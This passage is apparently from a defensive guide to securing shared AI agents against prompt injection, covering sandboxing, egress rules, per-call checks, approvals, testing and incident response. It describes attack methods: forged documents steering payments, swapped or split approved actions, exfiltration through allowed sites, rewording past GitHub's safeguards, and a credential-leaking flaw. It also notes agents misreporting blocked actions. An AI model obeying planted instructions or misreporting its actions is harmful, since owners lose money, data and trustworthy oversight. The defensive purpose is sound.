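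No software that tracks where data came from can help when the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says. If someone tells an agent to pay the bill in a file, the file is supposed to determine the payment, and the software cannot distinguish a forged bill from a real one. *The LLMbda Calculus* found this kind of case among the few remaining failures of several independent designs. One of the two injections counted as successful in CaMeL's original tests was of this kind. The other was a scoring error, in which the agent quoted a hotel review word for word and the benchmark counted the quotation as an attack.

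CaMeL also takes more work to set up and more time to run. The planner writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the owner has to describe each tool's exact output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, describes this as a modest one-off task. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on a different defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than prompts or filters because CaMeL has to generate whole programs.

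For a shared agent, the larger problem is that CaMeL trusts the request. If a contractor in the channel makes the request, the planner will carry it out, so the owner still has to limit the run to the contractor's rights. In a public repository, the agent can treat the owner's standing instructions as the trusted request and each stranger's issue as data. This works well for triage, where the plan is always to read an issue and choose a label, but badly for fixing bugs, because nobody can plan the fix before reading the report.

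### Keeping credentials and data inside

The remaining controls assume that an attacker has already misled the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* also assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. GitHub runs the agent in a container and keeps the credentials outside it, with the GitHub token in the gateway and the key to the model account in another proxy. As with Claude Tag's proxy, this protects the credentials from theft but not from misuse.

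GitHub warns that the model proxy does not check which program inside the container is calling it, so malicious code there could spend the owner's model budget. Owners can also undo the protection by passing a secret to a tool or custom step, so they should read the compiled workflow to see which parts receive secrets.

Keeping secrets away from a coding agent is awkward because the agent needs compilers, scripts and other files from the machine it runs on. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent could still see a secret in a folder that GitHub overlooked.

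Egress control limits which outside addresses the agent's environment can contact, which makes it harder to send stolen data out. GitHub's firewall allows only the domains on the owner's list. In Claude Tag, a request gets through if any one of three settings permits it: the rule for a connected service, the list of allowed domains, or the general network level. By default, the general level lets a new installation reach common package registries and developer sites. Removing a site from the domain list therefore doesn't block it if the general level still allows it. An owner who wants no general access has to set the level to None.

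Even that level doesn't keep outsiders' text away from Claude. Claude's web search runs on Anthropic's servers, where these network rules don't apply, and returns content from the pages it finds. Egress control also can't stop data from leaving through a permitted site, which is how it escaped in EchoLeak and in the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent. Strict rules break legitimate work too, since an agent that can't download a package may be unable to test its code. Claude Tag's proxy carries only web traffic, so a direct connection to a database fails even if the administrator has approved the address.

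### Checking each action in code

A network rule can allow an agent to contact a payment service, but it can't verify that the agent is paying the right person. Software has to do that by checking the values in each call. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic found that three toolkits lacked such a check by default: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

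To demonstrate the gap, he gave LangChain a call that would change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. He wrote the call himself, to stand in for a misled model, and used a mock payment system. LangChain carried out the change. ScopeGate, a control he had built, refused the same call because the attacker's account was not on the merchant's approved list.

ScopeGate applies its checks in a fixed order, and no model takes part:

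1. The tool must be on the owner's list.
2. Any restricted value, such as an account number, must be one the owner has approved.
3. A payment must be a valid number within the owner's limit.
4. An action that should happen only once must carry a key that prevents repeats.

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. In tests it refused all 48 prepared attacks. An attacking model, GLM-5.2, then made 40 attempts and learned the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorised calls; of the rest, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In simulated payment tasks, three models tried to make an unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials and were refused each time. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

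One researcher wrote the control, the policy and most of the attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how well ScopeGate would resist a determined outsider. An early version accepted an amount that was not a number. Once he corrected the comparison, no rewording of a prompt could bring the fault back, which is an advantage of enforcing the limit in ordinary code.

The approach works only where an owner can list the permitted values, which is easy for payout accounts but impossible for the wording of a reply. ScopeGate's published procedure also doesn't check who requested a call, only what the call contains. In a shared channel, the owner would therefore have to choose each run's policy according to who is taking part. Otherwise a contractor could request any payment that the list allows.

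### Staging changes before they take effect

GitHub adds a check after the agent has finished. During the run, the agent can read but not write. To post a comment or open a pull request, it saves a proposal. When it exits, software discards any proposed change of a kind the owner has not allowed, limits the number of changes, and removes unapproved links and known secrets. Another job then makes the remaining changes, with permission for only those kinds of change.

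Before GitHub makes the changes an agent proposes, a second model can review them for leaked secrets and malicious code. The second model has no write access, but if it detects a threat, GitHub makes none of the changes.

Staging reliably stops an agent from closing issues when the owner has allowed it only to label them, but it can't reliably stop a harmful comment when the owner allows comments. The search for secrets matches the exact values of stored credentials, so it would miss private source code. The reviewing model might catch the code, but the attacker's text can mislead that model too. In GitLost, Levi got past GitHub's safeguards by rewording his request.

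These checks also apply only to changes that take this route. GitHub cautions that an owner who gives the agent direct write access, or adds a custom job, creates a way to bypass them. The main drawback for the owner is delay. The agent can't post a question and wait for the answer, because nothing appears until the run is over. The second model also adds to the bill.

### What a person has to see before approving

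Some decisions need a person, such as whether a code change is a good idea. That person can protect the owner only if the screen shows what will really happen. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) tests this with a user who asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft on a web page. The page's only button is labelled as saving a draft but sends 5,000 to an attacker. A confirmation message based on the label matches the user's request, so the approver accepts it and the money is sent. When the message instead shows the action, recipient and amount that the page will submit, the same approver refuses.

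Forged comments can mislead an approver in the same way, so the information on the approval screen has to come from software that reads the pending action directly. The screen should show the recipient and amount for a payment, or the changed lines for a code change. It should also show who requested the action and which details came from an outsider. The agent's explanation can appear beside these facts if the screen clearly labels it as the agent's.

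An honest description is not enough if the agent can change the action afterwards. *Approve What, Exactly?* proposes tying each approval to one exact effect, so that anything else needs a new approval. Its tests include a compromised agent that swaps the action after approval, splits a large payment into amounts too small to need approval, reuses an old approval in a new session, or sends so many requests that the approver stops reading. Swapping the action and reusing an approval both fail if software enforces the tie. Preventing split payments requires a limit on the total amount, and preventing the flood requires a limit on the number of requests. The paper used simulated approvers, so its results don't show how carefully tired employees read requests.

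A GitHub workflow can require approval at two points. A reviewer can approve the run before it starts, but there is little to inspect because the agent hasn't proposed anything yet. A later gate pauses the run after the agent has staged its changes and the second model has reviewed them. GitHub's infrastructure enforces this gate, so the agent cannot skip it. The later gate is more useful for catching a harmful change, provided the reviewer opens the staged change and doesn't rely on the agent's summary.

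### A minimal configuration for issue triage

Forkast reports that after GitLost, GitHub recommended limiting an agent's token to one repository, restricting what the agent can write in public, restricting whose text it acts on, and requiring human review. A public triage agent can fully follow the first two recommendations. It can't ignore strangers, because its job is to handle their reports, and its labels hardly need advance review, because a maintainer can quickly change them.

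The workflow below chooses one label for each new issue. It uses the settings of GitHub Agentic Workflows as of October 2026.

```yaml
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
  roles: all
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [issues]
    allowed-repos: ["example-org/example-project"]
    min-integrity: none
network:
  allowed: [defaults]
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
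    allowed: [bug, question, documentation]
    max: 1
max-daily-ai-credits: 10000
---
Read issue ${{ github.event.issue.number }} and choose the label that fits it best.
```

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `on`, `issues`, `types: [opened]` | Starts a run when someone opens an issue. Later edits and comments do not start another. |
| `roles: all` | Lets strangers start the agent. Without this line, GitHub would skip their issues. |
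| `permissions`, `contents: read`, `issues: read` | Gives the agent's job read access to the code and issues, and no write access. |
| `tools`, `github`, `toolsets: [issues]` | Gives the agent GitHub's tools for issues and no other GitHub tools. |
| `allowed-repos` | Confines those tools to this public repository, so that the agent cannot fetch private code through them. |
| `min-integrity: none` | Lets the agent read reports from people with no history in the project. Posts by blocked accounts stay hidden. |
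| `network`, `allowed: [defaults]` | Permits only the basic addresses that the system needs. |
| `safe-outputs`, `add-labels` | Allows the agent to propose labels. It cannot comment, close issues or open pull requests. |
| `allowed: [bug, question, documentation]` | Rejects any label that is not on this list. |
| `max: 1` | Accepts one label per run. |
| `max-daily-ai-credits: 10000` | Skips further runs once the past day's spending exceeds the cap. The default limit for a single run is 1,000 credits. |
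| The instruction after the second `---` | Puts only the issue's number in the prompt. The agent then has to fetch the text through the gateway, where the owner's block list applies. |

The owner also has to supply a credential for the model, and this credential stays in the proxy. Older versions of the product had the `roles` setting in a different place, so the owner should compile the file and correct any errors before using it. GitHub's strict mode, which is on by default, adds more checks. A workflow compiled without it can't run in a public repository.

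With this configuration, a stranger who completely misleads the agent can only make it apply a wrong label from a list of three or use up the day's budget. The agent can't post a comment, and its tools can't reach anything the stranger couldn't already read. This holds only if the labels have no other effect, such as starting another workflow or marking an issue as approved for a different agent.

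A project can also run triage on a schedule, as Apache's *Issue Triage Agent* does on weekdays. Strangers then can't start runs, and the owner knows in advance how many there will be. But reporters wait longer, and one run reads many people's issues together, so a malicious issue could affect the labels on other people's issues.

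## Testing the agent and keeping its limits current

Whether a model follows planted instructions varies from one attempt to the next. Measuring how often it does takes thousands of trials, so most owners have to rely on published figures. An owner can directly test what a misled agent can reach, because that depends on ordinary software.

### How often injections succeed

The contest rates that OpenClaw cites, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from Gray Swan, a security company that ran the contest with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the participant wrote one piece of text, such as an email or part of a web page, which an agent then read during an ordinary task.

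In most scenarios, the reported rates leave out harmful actions that the agent's final reply revealed. With these included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and more resistant models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%. These higher figures are the better guide for an agent that sorts issues or mail unattended.

Other conditions favoured the attackers. Participants could see the conversation so far, they knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast for real deployments.

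Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest and never in the others. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker who finds an attack that works can reuse it against many owners.

Some newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 20.8%, so a newer model is not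 always much more resistant.

The same model can also do much worse in a different job. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts when Opus 4.8 worked as a coding agent, and 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. An owner should look for figures on the kind of work the agent will do. New figures appear often, since Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a separate bounty for attacks on agents as vendors deploy them.

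### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences look strong because their designers tested them only against a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested one such defence, Meta SecAlign, which had let through 2% of the standard attacks in the AgentDojo test suite. When the attacker could revise each attempt after seeing the result, the success rate rose to 96%. The study broke twelve defences, most with attack success rates above 90%. OpenClaw gives no source for its figure of over 80%, but this study supports it.

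The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The best fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases on average and the best adaptive one in 41.8%.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers tested current models using 16 attacking agents that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target model call a harmless tool unrelated to its task, such as one for logging a pulse rate when the task was to book a lesson. Because the goals were harmless, the researchers could measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source separately from whether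 it recognises harm.

Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant target. Against a second copy of itself, it resisted the first 150 queries in 87% of scenarios and all 320 allowed queries in 66%. Against weaker attacking models that could not see its reasoning, it resisted the first 150 queries in at least 96% of scenarios, so a target's resistance may decline as attackers get better models. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted the first 150 queries in only 1% to 5% of scenarios.

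These attackers had advantages that a stranger would usually lack. They received a score after every attempt, and the researchers had turned off Google's defences outside the model. A model might also refuse a harmful action more often than a harmless one. But recent Gemini models had scored below 1% on attacks reused from Gray Swan's contest, which suggests that a low score on old attacks is weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones.

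### What a low rate means in a public channel

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The table applies this to four of the measured rates.

| Success rate per attempt | Source of the rate | Attempts for an even chance of success | Chance of success within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
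| 0.2% | Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark | 347 | 63% |
| 0.5% | Opus 4.5 in the contest | 139 | 92% |
| 2.09% | Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, with safeguards | 33 | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro in the contest | 8 | Over 99.9% |

Real attack attempts are not independent, because a text that the model has already recognised as an attack will mostly fail again and some tasks are harder to subvert than others. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

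Attackers who learn from their attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Attacks on Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320. At a constant success rate, the figure for 320 queries would have been about 26%. The formula is therefore good enough to judge whether an attack is likely to succeed during a deployment, but not to predict when.

### Does a resistant model make access limits unnecessary?

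An owner might reasonably ask why a highly resistant model also needs strict access limits. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. OpenClaw calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" of defence, and the open models' poor results are a reason to choose carefully.

But even after 129 clean results, the true failure rate in such scenarios could be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if only 0.2% of attempts succeed, an attack through a busy public channel will probably succeed eventually. A better model makes successful attacks rarer, but the harm from each one still depends on the agent's access. The triage agent configured earlier would apply a wrong label, while an agent with publishing credentials could release malicious software to every user.

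Nor does resistance to planted instructions help against the direct requests and forged facts described earlier.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a further reason to put limits outside the model. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Like GitHub's check for stored credentials, such a filter has to be programmed with what to look for.

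Relying on the model is easier to justify when an agent rarely reads hostile text. If a private team's agent reads ten attacks a year and each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 2%. The owner could accept that risk for rights whose misuse is easy to reverse, such as editing a draft.

### A test plan

The tester needs one account for each class of party on the owner's list. For a public repository, these might be a stranger, a past contributor, someone with the triage role and a maintainer. For a chat channel, they might be a guest, a customer, employees with and without the relevant access, and a bot. Each account needs a real role on the platform, because merely claiming a role in a message doesn't test the platform's checks.

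The tester then puts marker data (a unique, harmless, made-up string) in every place the limit protects, such as a private repository, a private channel, a customer record or a mailbox. A different marker in each place shows where a leak came from. Tests of write access need a dummy record or an empty branch, so that a failed defence harms nobody.

The tester uses each account to try the four actions in the table. The tester should run each test twice, once as a direct request and once by placing the request in text that the agent reads while working for someone else.

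| Action | What the tester tries | Where the tester checks | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Get a marker that this party may not see | The connected system's access log and everything the agent posted or sent | The run never fetched the marker, and no output contains it |
| Write | Change the dummy record or branch | The record or branch itself | Nothing changed, or the change is waiting for the required approval |
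| Remember | Save a harmless false fact, then ask about it from another account and channel | The stored memory and the text loaded into the later run | The fact stayed within the limits set for its author |
| Schedule | Create a job that posts a marker the next day | The list of scheduled jobs, then the channel a day later | No job exists, or it is waiting for the required approval |

Testers should not use the agent's own account of what happened to decide the result. In Gray Swan's contest, most successful attacks by definition left no sign in the final reply. An agent can also claim to have done something that the software blocked.

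The test also includes an authorised employee's account, which should be able to read the marker. If it can't, the agent may be broken, and the guest's failure to read the marker doesn't show that the access limits work.

A refusal by the model doesn't show whether the software would have stopped the action, so the tester should also make the forbidden call directly, with the run's credentials, as Mellafe Zuvic did with LangChain. If the software blocks the call, that part of the limit holds regardless of what the model does.

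Tests that depend on the model need many repeats. Dziemian and colleagues found that some successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model. Showing with 95% confidence that an attack's success rate is below 1% takes about 300 failed attempts in a row, so a dozen refusals are weak evidence. The memory tests also need a delay of days or many sessions, because a planted note may have no effect at first.

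### Automated auditing with AgentXploit

The test plan checks routes that the owner already knows about. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a research system that searches an agent's source code for others. One agent, the analyser, looks for ways an outsider's text could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and records the evidence. A second agent, the exploiter, then attacks a running copy of the tested agent, using only the routes open to an outsider. A separate program decides whether the attack worked.

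The analyser looks for flaws like one in an old version of AutoGPT, an open-source agent. A function for copying repositories added the owner's GitHub credentials to whatever web address the model supplied, so an attacker who influenced that address could receive the credentials. OpenAI's Codex, the coding agent used for comparison, opened the relevant file but missed the flaw.

The researchers tested AgentXploit on 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects, including OpenClaw and LangChain. Over three runs, it found and exploited 59.3% of them on average. Codex, running on the same model, exploited 38.4%, or 46.3% when it could use as many tokens as AgentXploit. In 13 cases, the attack came through material the agent retrieved, such as a document. AgentXploit succeeded in 59.0% of these and Codex in 28.2%, though the difference is uncertain with so few cases.

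Finding the vulnerability was harder than exploiting it. In the run that Liang and colleagues examined most closely, 20 of 29 failures occurred because the analyser missed the vulnerability. When the researchers gave the exploiter a description of the vulnerability, it succeeded in 88.0% of cases. On AgentDojo, where the injection point is already known, the exploiter succeeded in 79.2% of tasks, compared with 52.7% for AgentVigil, an earlier automated attacker. The target in the AgentDojo test was GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026.

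AgentXploit also found eight vulnerabilities outside the benchmark, but some of its reports were false alarms. Of its five reports on one project, two were the kind of vulnerability the researchers wanted, one was a different security problem, and two were wrong.

An owner who runs an open-source agent could use such a tool before deployment and after major updates. A clean report would not show that the agent is safe, because the system missed about 40% of the known vulnerabilities. The system also needs the agent's source code, which customers of a hosted product don't have. It can't determine whether the owner meant a contractor to see the customer database, so tests using real accounts are still necessary.

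### What to log

After a suspicious action, an investigator needs to find out who started the run and whose text the agent had read. The table lists what the owner's software should record.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The run's identifier, its trigger and the time | Which event started the run |
| The invoker's permanent account identifier or, for a scheduled job, its creator and last editor | Who caused the run |
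| Every item the agent read, with its author, source and exact version | Whose text could have influenced the run |
| Every memory entry loaded, with the run that saved it | Whether an earlier run passed on an attack |
| Every tool call with its values, the credential used and the result, including refusals | What the agent did and tried to do |
| Every approval, with the approver and the exact action approved | Whether a person allowed the action |
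| Every output, its destination and who could read it | Who received information |
| The model, instructions and access settings in force | Which limits applied |

Software outside the agent should write these records, and the agent should not be able to change them. Since they will contain private messages, only investigators should be able to read them. The records can narrow down which authors might have caused an action, but they can't prove which one did.

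Connected services often record only the agent's account. To trace an action to a person, Pluto Security recommends starting from the service's own log, following the link to the Slack thread, and then confirming who made the request. The network record that Claude Tag administrators can download is not enough on its own because it omits Git and MCP traffic. Putting the run's identifier in each commit message or ticket would make the records easier to match.

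Pluto advises owners to rehearse this search before an incident, particularly for scheduled jobs, whose entries may not name their creator. It also recommends alerts for new or changed jobs, new connections, newly permitted websites, spending near the limit, and unusual actions by the agent's accounts in important systems.

### When to review the limits

A limit that was right when the owner set it can become too loose when circumstances change, even if no one edits it. Each such change calls for a new review and a repeat of the relevant tests.

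| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| A guest or another company joins a channel | Access attached directly to the channel, its notes and instructions, and old answers the newcomer can read |
| A private channel becomes public | Everything the channel's agent can reach, since any member may now be able to join and use it |
| A repository becomes public | Triggers that strangers can now use, author filters, and secrets in old comments, code or logs |
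| The agent gets a new tool, plugin or credential | Whether the agent can now reach private data, change something or send information out in a way it couldn't before |
| An employee leaves | Scheduled jobs they created, their channel memberships and any personal account the agent uses |
| The vendor changes a default or the model | Every setting the owner had left at its default, and all the tests that depend on the model |

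The person who invites a guest may not know what the agent can reach, so the owner should make the review part of the invitation process. Claude Tag helps a little because, according to Anthropic, Claude posts a notice when the first guest joins a channel where it has been replying, unless the channel has Full access. It posts no such notice in a channel shared with another company.

A departing employee's jobs need a named new owner or an end date. Pluto suggests keeping a separate list of jobs and the people responsible for them, and checking it whenever someone leaves.

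Changes to a vendor's defaults are the easiest to miss, because nobody in the owner's organisation made them. For example, Claude Tag's rules on group messages and unprompted replies changed between July and December 2026. An owner can set important options explicitly and run the marker tests on a schedule to catch unannounced changes.

### After a suspected attack

The owner should first stop new runs and end those in progress, including scheduled jobs, without destroying the evidence. In Claude Tag, switching Claude off for a channel keeps the channel's data, and only an administrator can switch it back on. Removing Claude from the channel also keeps the data, but a member can add it back. Removing the channel's settings from the console deletes its sessions, memory and scheduled jobs, and uninstalling the app deletes the whole workspace's Claude data.

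Turning off the switch for all channels does not stop Claude in a channel or workspace whose own switch is on. In channels shared between workspaces of a large Slack installation, existing threads and scheduled jobs can also keep running after an administrator turns off the switch for all channels. The owner therefore has to check that activity has stopped. Automatic deletion of old sessions may also continue, so someone should save the transcripts early.

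Next, the owner should revoke every credential the run could use, including any it could reach through another workflow, as in the Cline attack. Deleting an access bundle in Claude Tag removes its credentials, but Anthropic warns that running sessions may keep them for a short time. If an attacker could have copied a credential, the owner has to cancel it at the service that issued it. Cline deleted the wrong token, so the owner should try the old credential afterwards to confirm that the service rejects it.

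The investigator should inspect memory and schedules before the agent returns, because Claude Tag restores a channel's notes and jobs when someone adds Claude back. The inspection should cover entries that the suspect run created or changed, and later runs that loaded them, because deleting a false note does not remove copies that other runs have made. Instructions, linked documents and configuration files need the same check.

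The investigator can then trace what the run sent out or changed: messages, emails, code, tickets and requests to outside addresses. Other agents may have read those outputs, so their runs need checking too. The owner can then reverse harmful changes and tell the people whose information leaked.

Before restarting the agent, the owner should reproduce the attack in an isolated copy with marker data and confirm that the new limit blocks it. The owner can then restart the agent with only the access it needs to do its job.
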